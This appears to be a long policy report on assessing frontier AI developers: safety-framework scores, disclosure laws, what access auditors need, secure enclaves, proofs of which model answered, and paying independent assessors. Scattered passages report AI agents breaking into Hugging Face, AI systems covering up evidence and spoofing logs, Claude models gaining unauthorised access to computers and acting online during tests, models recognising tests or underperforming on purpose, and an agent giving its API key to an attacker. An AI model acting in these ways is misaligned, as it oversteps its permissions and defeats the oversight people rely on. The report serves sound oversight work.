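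A high score on the index would not show that a model is safe, or even that the company has a plan for a dangerous one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit SaferAI compared 12 companies' plans, called safety frameworks, with practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company. To score well on one criterion, for example, a company had to state the maximum risk it would accept in each area, such as a number of deaths from a chemical weapon.

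Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. Low marks were predictable because the standard was aspirational and AI companies have had only a few years to develop their practices. But a typical company could still have almost tripled its score by adopting commitments its peers had already made, since a framework that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 51%.

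The gap was widest in governance, where the best existing commitments together would earn 75% but the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Even the best commitments on risk analysis would together earn only 28%, which suggests that this part is hard. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many also used phrases such as "may consider" when describing a pause in development, so an outsider could not easily say that they had broken a commitment.

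These scores measure what a framework contains, not what the company does. A careful company that writes little would score badly, and a company with an impressive framework might not follow it. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. Scoring also takes judgement. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third. Meta scored slightly above Google DeepMind here but well below it in another ranking that looked at more than frameworks.

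Companies have since written fuller frameworks. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had published or updated theirs as US and EU deadlines approached. Some of these documents still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. The laws seem to have increased the amount of text more than the strength of the commitments.

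### Whether readers can follow the changes

In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged it too early to assess in detail how the new transparency laws affect companies' handling of risk. The closest thing to a compliance study so far is *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which examines whether companies tell readers what they change when they revise a framework. Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven companies. For each important change, he checked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

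Eight of the revisions came with an account of what had changed, but these accounts did not explain 64% of the important changes in those revisions. For about half of these, the account mentioned the general subject but left the reader to find the details. For the rest, or 30% of all the important changes, it did not mention even the subject. Longer accounts were not much more complete. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

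Across the 12 revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not explain 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research had been progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from the rates of 2020 to 2024. The revised version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

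Zhu does not conclude that companies hide these changes deliberately, and staff who write announcements may just be more enthusiastic about additions. The exact figures also warrant caution, because AI models did the first pass of the coding and the reliability checks, and no other human coded the changes independently. The results of the checks differed most on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. Grouping changes by section of the document reduces the 64% to 49%, which is still a lot for a reader to miss.

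The law does not seem to have reduced unexplained changes yet. Their rate was 60% in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, though this is too small a sample to show that the law failed. SB 53 requires a company to publish a justification within 30 days of a "material modification" to its framework, and the EU Code requires a list of changes that explains how and why they were made. A company can meet both requirements with a general statement that it has made its procedures more flexible. xAI published no account of its revision between December 2025 and June 2026, in which Zhu counted 44 important changes. Whether this broke California's law depends partly on what counts as a "material modification", which the statute does not define.

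Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every important change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the framework. Publishing a marked-up copy of the old text would provide most of this information with almost no extra work. Anthropic already publishes such copies for most of its revisions, though not for its largest one. The proposal would let an assessor who audits a company against the new version know what the old one contained, though it would not stop the company from weakening its framework.

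### Following one biological-weapons test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its model helps beginners with one step in making a biological weapon. It sets 40 people a harmless substitute task. Nine of the 20 who use the model succeed, compared with four of the 20 who have only the internet. The developer concludes that the model gives "no statistically significant help" and is below the threshold in its framework.

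Under SB 53, the public would get a summary of the assessment, its result, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Someone who also read the company's framework could check that the company had run the kind of test described there. The company could withhold details on public-safety grounds if it explained in general terms what it had removed. But if it left out the number of participants, the summary would be accurate but misleading, because with groups this small, the result is compatible with the model giving no help or raising the success rate by about 50 percentage points.

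California's Office of Emergency Services would not automatically receive more information about this test, because the danger comes from customers' use of the model rather than the developer's internal use. The EU's AI Office would receive the company's analysis of the risk and its safeguards before the model went on the European market. It could also request more information, and an official with some statistical training would ask for the group sizes.

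The contract determines what an assessor can see. In an audit at level 2 of the assurance scale, the assessor could expect to see the task, the participants' conversations with the model and any earlier trials, and could repeat part of the work with the safeguards off. If it found that the company had run the trial twice and reported the more reassuring result, it could tell the public, without describing the task, that the evidence did not support the company's conclusion.

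Very little of the information about a biological-weapons test is dangerous. The task and the model's most useful answers could help an attacker, so a developer should share them only with people who can protect them. It should publish the number of people in each group, the success rates and whether the safeguards were on, because these are the facts the public most needs to judge the result.

Timing depends on what the company finds. If the model had clearly helped, officials and biosecurity experts would need to know at once, while the public could reasonably wait for the details until the company had improved its safeguards. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of a policy institute, told Transformer that the public should also hear about new capabilities sooner after companies notice them, so that it has more time to prepare.

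### Objections to disclosure and the case for tiers

The usual answer to worries about disclosure is to give different recipients different amounts of detail. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the models that companies use internally. It proposes that developers publish a general report, redacted where necessary, and give the sensitive details to regulators and trusted assessors.

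The most serious objection to publication is that it could help attackers. Charnock and colleagues distinguish the training that shapes a model's behaviour, which a company can usually describe without exposing a weakness, from the monitors and filters that catch violations. But keeping a filter secret can also leave its flaws undiscovered. British and American government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards after the companies gave them access to non-public versions, and the companies used the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Confidential disclosure can improve security in a way that neither publication nor silence would.

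Developers can often share useful information without revealing trade secrets, because it can be less precise than the information rivals would value. A developer can report what share of its computing power goes to its internal models without giving the number of chips. It can also tell a regulator immediately that a new model belongs to an existing family, and tell everyone else a little later. But if a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to automated AI research, rivals might speed up their own. Charnock and colleagues would share such information only with third parties or regulators.

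Requiring developers to publish whatever they find may also discourage them from testing for problems, a concern that Charnock and colleagues take from METR. Confidential reporting reduces the embarrassment, but a company may fear its regulator more than bad publicity. SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because it requires a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the duty to make an assessment comes mainly from the company's own framework. The better remedy is to fix a minimum set of tests in advance, so that a company commits a violation if it skips a test but not if it finds a problem.

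Some companies may prefer breaking a disclosure law to complying with it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues this about training data, where an honest summary could expose a developer to a copyright or privacy case that costs far more than the penalty for not disclosing. In California that penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. Tiered disclosure would help little here, because the company least wants to share the information with the people who have the strongest claim to it.

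Companies might also complain about the work involved. Charnock and colleagues list questions about capabilities, use, safeguards and governance, partly drawing on METR's earlier work on matters such as who can use internal models and how staff can raise concerns. They pick out four as the priority:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones?
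- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to its training process does a human expert review, and how?

A company would answer these questions at least every 90 days, and sooner after a significant change. Much of the work overlaps with the quarterly summaries for California. The fourth question is particularly good because the answer must be a number that would show whether human control was declining, and it is harder to be evasive with a number than with a description of "appropriate oversight".

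The proposal's weak point is that developers would, for now, decide which information belongs in which tier. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to mislead because their reports create a written record that regulators can use later. But the record deters deception only if someone eventually learns the truth, and Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may find a report on internal models hard to verify.

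A claim of secrecy can be a pretext, so someone who has seen the full version needs to check the redactions. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Neither state law requires such a statement for the documents that companies publish themselves. Adding one would take little extra work once an assessor had access to the originals.

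## Giving assessors access without giving away secrets

An assessor needs only the original document to check a company's redactions, but usually needs more to check its conclusion, such as the model itself or records of how the company built and used it. Developers worry that whatever they show an assessor will reach rivals, thieves or the public, so the parties have to agree on the minimum access the assessment requires and on how to protect what the assessor sees.

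In early 2024 most outside assessors had black-box access, meaning they could only send prompts to a model and read its replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this was not enough. Prompts alone rarely show why a model fails, and an assessor who finds no failure may have missed the prompt that would cause one. The paper called for white-box access, which lets an assessor see and alter the model's internals, and for "outside-the-box" access to the developer's code, data, documents and own test results.

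### Running the model

An assessor who uses the public interface sees no company secrets and tests the same product that customers use. But the company can recognise the assessor's account, suspend it for sending dangerous prompts, or change the model during the assessment.

Access to unreleased versions lets an assessor find a problem while the company can still delay the launch. It also lets the assessor study models that the company uses only internally, as METR did for its Frontier Risk Report. The companies involved shared non-public information about how they used these models, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

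An assessor who sees a refusal can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a safeguard blocked the answer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, switches off developers' filters to measure a model's underlying capabilities, since a capable attacker might get past the filters. The model may still refuse because it was trained to. To avoid that, the developer has to supply a version without the refusal training.

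Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this text from customers or show only a summary. The full text can reveal that a model recognized that a task was a test, or that it found a rule and worked around it. The text is incomplete evidence, because an answer can depend on something that never appears in the reasoning. It is also valuable to rivals, who could train their own models on it. METR (2026) puts hidden reasoning in the same sensitive category as unreleased models and models without safeguards.

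Output probabilities show how close a model came to an answer it did not give. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, and at each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = p(first token) × p(second token) × … × p(last token)

The probability a model gives each token takes the prompt and the earlier tokens into account. Suppose a model would give one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. With a billion users, that could still happen often. An assessor who samples 1,000 replies has about a 90% chance of never seeing the answer, while an assessor with the token probabilities can calculate its probability directly. The calculation covers only the exact wording that the assessor thought to check.

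### Looking inside the model

A developer can let an assessor fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, through an interface and without handing over the weights. Safety training may teach a model to refuse a request without removing the knowledge needed to answer it. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples restores a dangerous skill, someone who stole the weights could restore it too. Fine-tuning can also reveal abilities in a model that deliberately does badly on tests. But it may produce a more dangerous model, which somebody then has to guard and delete.

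An assessor who has the weights can also study the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. For example, the assessor can train a simple classifier on the activations to detect when the model treats a prompt as a test, then suppress that signal and see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. The weights also let the assessor calculate how a small change in each part of the input would alter the output. This helps the assessor find wording that defeats a safeguard, which a tester limited to prompts has to guess.

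Later work only partly supports the case for white-box access. In experiments by Goyal and colleagues, the value of that access depended on the claim being assessed. Attempts to interpret much smaller networks also suggest that an assessor could have a frontier model's weights and still understand very little of what the model does.

### Seeing the company's records and talking to its staff

The case for outside-the-box access has held up better. Training logs show what data and rewards shaped a model and which earlier versions the company saved. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR argued that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators could then trace the agents' motives back to the training that produced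 them. Access to the models alone might show that the behaviour can recur, but not where it came from.

Records of computing use show how much computation the company ran and for which projects. Internal documents show what managers knew when they approved a release. Interviews can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as a safety researcher's objection in a meeting. METR ranks this sort of material above access to the models. METR's most sensitive category covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents.

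Records can also be false. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. An assessor who receives a log needs to know which people and AI agents could have written to it. In October 2026 METR recommended that companies treat the tools that record agents' actions as security-critical infrastructure, because AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

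### The least access for six claims

| Claim | Least access that could verify it | Why less would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| The public product refuses at least 99% of a set of dangerous requests | Public interface, with a promise not to block the assessor's accounts | The company's own results leave it to choose the requests |
| Without safeguards, the next model completes under 5% of a set of expert hacking tasks | Unreleased version without filters or refusal training; its written reasoning; fine-tuning | A low score could come from refusals or deliberate underperformance |
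| The model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test | Written reasoning and activations, with permission to alter the activations | Replies alone do not show what the model recognised |
| Customers get the model that the assessor tested | Public interface, plus proofs for a random sample of replies or an inspection of the company's serving records | Two different models can give very similar replies |
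| The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above a set size | Continuous records of all computing use and a checked list of chips | Tests of known models cannot reveal an unknown one |
| The safety team saw the complete test results before it approved the release | Dated documents, test logs and confidential interviews | A signed approval does not show what the team had seen |

Only the claim about recognising tests requires the assessor to work with the model's internals, and the methods for doing so are still too immature to verify that claim with much confidence. Most of these claims could be checked without the developer sharing its weights, so demanding the weights for every audit creates a risk of theft for little benefit. The table applies only if the developer supplies the right model and complete records.

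### Keeping the material inside the company

The simplest protection is to have assessors read documents in the company's offices, or on a company laptop that logs every file and blocks copying. METR's researchers worked on site at OpenAI for their investigation, and Anthropic has since given METR access similar to an employee's (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). This arrangement makes leaks less likely, but a company that controls the laptop can see what the assessor is reading, so if it had something to hide, it would know when the assessor was close to finding it.

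Another option is a clean team. In mergers, this is a small group of named people who can see a rival's prices or plans, while managers who could exploit that information cannot. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of an audit team could view the most sensitive material on site under a restrictive non-disclosure agreement, then tell the other auditors whether it supports the company's claim. This works well for a narrow question, such as whether a redacted paragraph contains what the company said it did, but less well when the conclusion depends on judgement, because the rest of the team cannot check the reasoning.

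Brundage and colleagues also propose having an AI system summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. This could let an assessor search millions of internal messages without reading them. But if the developer's own model did the summarising, an audit of that model's honesty would partly depend on the model being honest. An assessor could reduce this problem by using another company's model, if the developer agreed to give it access, and by reading a random sample of the originals.

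The assessor needs internal controls too. In February 2026 METR described a system of six confidentiality levels, from public information to material that only one project team can see. The level appears in the names of documents and chat channels, so staff do not have to remember it. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can query it or read its output. They avoid naming the developer even in private conversations with colleagues who already know its identity. Staff can log in to most services only from approved devices, and new staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews.

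Some of METR's precautions concern leaks that an ordinary non-disclosure agreement might not prevent. A meeting title on a booking screen can give away a project. Saying "we don't have access to that model" can reveal something about the models METR does have, and so can a bet on a public prediction market. The precautions are sensible, but they rely on busy people remembering them in conversation, so METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

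### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so even the machine's owner cannot read what runs there. An assessor and a developer can combine their secrets inside it without either seeing the other's. Before sending anything, each side checks an attestation, a statement that identifies the software on the machine and is signed with a key built into the hardware. If the software is not what both sides approved, the check fails and they can stop.

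OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the process. Each side first posted a mock version of its material, with the right format but invented contents. A researcher used the mocks to write the test code, then submitted it with rules on its inputs and outputs. Both sides reviewed and signed the code, then sent the real material, encrypted, to an enclave on an Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud. The enclave ran the test, returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

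The trial also used stand-ins for the "real" material. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced AISI's confidential questions. The trial showed that two organisations could go through the steps when neither had a secret at stake. The process took 28 minutes even with everyone on the same call, and only 71 seconds of that was computing. If the secrets were real, lawyers and security staff would get involved, and approval would presumably take much longer. The researcher could also see the model's architecture, which a frontier developer would want to hide.

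A test with real secrets followed in August 2026. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the audit nonprofit AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used unpublished prompts to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare hiding the prompts to keeping exam questions from a student, since a developer that saw the prompts could train its next model on them.

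The Gemini trial was progress, but it tested Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which was already more than a year old. The largest models run on many chips at once, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of a model. Long tests of AI agents would be harder to seal off than a list of questions, because agents need tools and sometimes the internet. The parties must also trust the chip maker and the attestation service, which rival governments may be unwilling to do. The enclave in the trial ran in Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on Google's technology to keep their questions private from the company.

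In principle, approved code in an enclave could also examine a model's activations and return only a summary, so an assessor would not be limited to asking the model questions and reading its answers. The developer would see the code and might learn the assessor's method from it, but would not see the examples the assessor used.

### Proving which model answered

A company could give customers a different model from the one it gave the assessor, or an intruder could alter the replies. Cryptography offers a way to check for both without revealing the model's weights.

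Anthropic released a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November 2026. The provider publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then generate a proof that the model with that fingerprint produced a given reply to a given prompt. Anyone with the commitment, the prompt and the reply can check the proof on an ordinary processor. An assessor that recorded the commitment of the model it tested could later ask for proofs that the same model produced replies customers had received.

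Until recently, proofs of inference were impractically slow for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir, March 2026) reported that existing systems took hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. On the same model, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second with a single H100 chip, so 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

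That still takes far more computing than running the model normally. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the overhead as about 72 times the chip time a model normally needs to read a prompt, rising to 94 times under the heaviest load. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check. The provider also needs about 39 minutes to prepare the commitment, which then covers roughly 16 million requests.

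An assessor needs proofs for only a sample of replies, which matters because no company would pay 72 times as much to prove every one. If a provider secretly used a different model for 1% of its replies, an assessor who checked 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitute, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. At FlashProve's speed, one chip could generate the 300 proofs in about 47 minutes, and checking them would take under an hour and a half. The provider must not know which replies the assessor will choose until it has sent those replies.

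The larger obstacle is that FlashProve does not yet match how companies run their models. It proves the output of a version that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely token, whereas commercial services normally use a different kind of arithmetic and some randomness. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, of 192 replies generated with that other arithmetic, none matched FlashProve's version at every token. A spot check of a normal service would therefore wrongly flag an honest provider. A looser standard would tolerate some differences, but it would also make it easier for a dishonest provider to cheat undetected.

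FlashProve also handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, far less than a long conversation, and works only on models that activate just part of their network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. Anthropic presents it as a research prototype and has announced no plan to use it in Claude. Even a perfect proof would identify only the model, so the assessor would have to check separately whether the company had removed a filter around it.

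An assessor who can run the model can already use checks that take less computation. In TOPLOC, a method from Hagemann (2025), the provider sends a compact summary of the model's activations with its reply, and the assessor runs the same model on the same text to compare. In the paper's tests, TOPLOC caught every change to the model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm, and checking was up to 100 times faster than the original run. But the assessor needs the weights, which the developer wants to protect. A secure copy on the company's premises might be a reasonable compromise until the proofs improve.

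*AViD Workshop 2026* describes groups that discussed extending the method to prove how much computing a training run used. A company could then prove that a run stayed below a limit without revealing its data or methods. The proof would cover only runs the company disclosed, so the assessor would still need a full account of the chips.

### Trade secrets, privacy and nationality

Companies already share secrets with financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers, as Brundage and colleagues point out, so information can be valuable and still be shared with outsiders. Access is harder to arrange for AI assessors because they are supposed to tell the public something about what they saw. The practical answer is for the company and the assessor to agree in advance which facts are secret. The categories should be specific, such as "the architecture of the model", because a category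 like "anything commercially sensitive" would let the company object to almost any criticism.

An assessor that has examined several rival developers can spot weak practices that look normal from inside one company, but it could also accidentally pass one company's technique to another. METR tells staff to base comments about developers on public information. For example, they may compare two models' published results. Outside official communication, they should avoid saying that no company is close to a given ability. This protects the companies and lets METR keep working with all of them, but it often prevents the people who know most about the industry from saying what they think of it.

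Records of real use are some of the best evidence about fraud, emotional dependence and other harms, but they contain users' medical questions and private messages. Removing names is not enough, since the text itself may identify someone. The assessor could instead send the company code to run on the records and receive only totals. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that use sensitive data in this way. But a total would be far too low if the company's detector found 12 harmful conversations and missed 1,000 more, so the assessor should also read a small random sample of the records on a company device.

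Export controls can exclude assessors the company would be happy to admit. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, even if it happens in the United States. The rules may cover technical details but not a model's ordinary replies, so a team might have to divide the work by citizenship. METR already treats models with government restrictions on access as sensitive. Checking nationality and any need for a licence before the work starts is tedious but much better than losing assessors partway through. Enclaves may help because a foreign assessor could test a model without receiving its weights.

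### The assessor as a target

A thief who cannot get into a frontier developer may try the assessor instead, which holds some of the same secrets and usually has far fewer security staff. METR disclosed two incidents from 2026. In March, a researcher without access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. AI had written much of the application, and a flaw in it disabled the login check without any warning. An attacker then asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets a program use a model, and the agent provided it.

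Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of access to public models. METR did not notice for some time, because its evaluations normally use a lot of computing and produce many errors. The developer had provided the access free, so there was no bill to alert METR, and METR could not set a spending limit on the key. Separating ordinary access from sensitive access limited the damage, because the key did not open any unreleased model.

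The separation was weaker in May. Attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff. At about the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to reach unpublished data in a database. The database should have held only results from public models, but someone had included sensitive model data by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR believes that the attackers never discovered it and that no sensitive data leaked in either incident. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications to separate infrastructure and improved its monitoring.

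METR has a security certification and outside consultants. Smaller assessors may well lack these protections and be easier to steal from, so developers can reasonably insist on some security standard before they grant deep access. But an expensive standard could leave only a few large firms able to qualify, and a company could use it to exclude a critic. A fairer rule would tie the requirements to what the assessor holds, so that an assessor who stores a model's weights would need stronger defences than one who reads documents on a company laptop.

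An assessor's systems can also fail to contain a model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers during tests. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and a mistake in a third party's test environment had connected them to the internet. In a separate test by UK AISI, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online. In October UK AISI published an account of the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Until assessors can show that their test environments can contain a model, the safest place to run one without safeguards is a closed network, with any internet access limited to the sites the test requires.

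## Choosing and paying assessors

An assessor with deep access and excellent security can still be too lenient with the company it examines. The company usually chooses the assessor, pays its fees and can replace it the next year. In frontier AI, the company also controls access to the models and may later offer the assessor's staff better-paid jobs. Even an honest assessor who expects to need the client again may give it the benefit of the doubt on close calls, and safety assessments involve many of them.

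Brundage and colleagues point out that even when the fee is fixed in advance, an auditor may think future work or access depends on a favourable finding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report has to wonder, "Is my business going to dry up?"

Refusing fees does not fully solve the problem either. METR takes no money from AI companies, but according to NPR, it has disclosed that access to unreleased models and free computing give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and some of the people on the project had close personal relationships with company employees.

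A company can also influence what its staff tell an assessor, because employees who fear for their jobs will say less. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

### Enron and its auditor

The best-known failure of this kind involved the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Andersen ignored warning signs of fraud because it did not want to lose Enron's business, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025). Enron's collapse wiped out thousands of jobs and pensions.

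In 2002 the US Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the other services that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and put those auditors under a new oversight body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). But companies still hire and pay their own auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

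Accenture is now in a similar position with Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would embed assessors from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and pay for their work. Accenture has a separate deal with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press releases addressed the potential conflict. A harsh report could cost Accenture more than the assessment fee, just as a harsh audit could have cost Andersen more than its audit fee, though this is not evidence that Faculty's assessors will be lenient.

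### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions. The system already had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams needed a certificate, which the regulator had to renew every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

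The safeguards did not work. Plants that reported a payment paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common type in the study, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. For 2009 and 2010 they randomly chose 233 plants for a new scheme and left the other 240 under the old one. The new scheme made four changes:

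- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

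Under the old scheme, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a pollutant was within the legal limit. The new scheme reduced this by 80%, to about 6%. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the team's report to a funder, shows that 73% of the old scheme's audit readings for particles from boiler chimneys fell just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the independent re-checks.

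Some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firms reported more truthfully at plants in the new scheme. This is probably the most important result for AI, because it suggests that honest reporting depends heavily on an auditor's incentives and that picking a reputable firm may not be enough.

Average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a plant slightly over the limit faced little risk from an honest report. In a parallel trial, the researchers more than doubled the number of government inspections. In preliminary results, the regulator cited more plants for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

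The new audits cost about $580 more per plant each year, including $180 for the re-checks.

### How far the results apply to AI

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show whether random assignment would work without re-checks, or whether either would work without higher pay. They argue that each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the extra money, and if plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business. The study also covered only two years, and re-checkers might start to collude with auditors over a longer period.

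Pollution is easier to re-check than AI safety. Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers measured the same chemicals with the same technology, typically ten days apart. An AI system can respond differently to the same input, and the access an evaluator gets can shape its whole method, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains. Two honest assessors may therefore disagree. If their pay depended on agreement, they might report what they expect each other to conclude instead of their own conclusions.

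There are also far fewer frontier developers than polluting plants. If six developers each had one audit a year, a 20% chance of a re-check would mean about one re-check a year across the industry. Ranking a handful of assessors for bonuses would mostly reward luck. It would make more sense for a second team to repeat a small part of every audit.

Annual random assignment would be wasteful too, because each new team would spend weeks learning the developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need this sort of preparation. An outside body could assign an assessor for perhaps three years, from a list of those with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest. The developer could object to an assessor by giving reasons, but it could not choose the replacement.

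AI auditing may also have less misreporting to fix than the experiment suggests. The experiment covered small and medium-sized plants and the private firms that audited them. The researchers expected less misreporting at larger plants, whose auditors were mostly big non-profit institutions with reputations to protect. METR is more like those institutions than like a firm selling cut-price pollution tests. AI auditing would look more like Gujarat's old system if many firms competed on price for audits that developers bought only to satisfy a law.

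### Who should pay

Illinois's SB 315 may help create that market. The law will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This guarantees assessors some work, but appears to leave the developer as their client.

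| Who pays | Who uses or favours it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer under assessment | Anthropic, for Accenture's current work; Illinois, in effect | Quick to arrange | The developer can hire someone more lenient |
| A pool funded by all developers | Koivula and Tlaie; Anthropic, in the long term | No single developer controls an assessor's income | Developers may jointly control the pool |
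| Insurers | Brundage and colleagues see promise in it | An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk | It has little interest in losses it does not cover |
| Government | The UK, through AISI; Anthropic, in the long term | Developers have no hold over the money | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Philanthropy | METR | Independent of both developers and officials | Donors can leave or have interests of their own |

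Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, and that funding should eventually come from "pooled or government sources." It was also discussing pilots with METR and other nonprofits, which would use their own money.

Koivula and Tlaie propose the most detailed plan for a pooled fund. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million on 2025 figures. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would both choose and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover more than one high-assurance audit a year.

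Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to collect the first contributions. A company that disliked its assessor could threaten to stop contributing, but a legal duty to pay would prevent this. The proposed levy on capital spending would also fall lightly on developers that rent their computing power, so total spending on computing would be a fairer basis.

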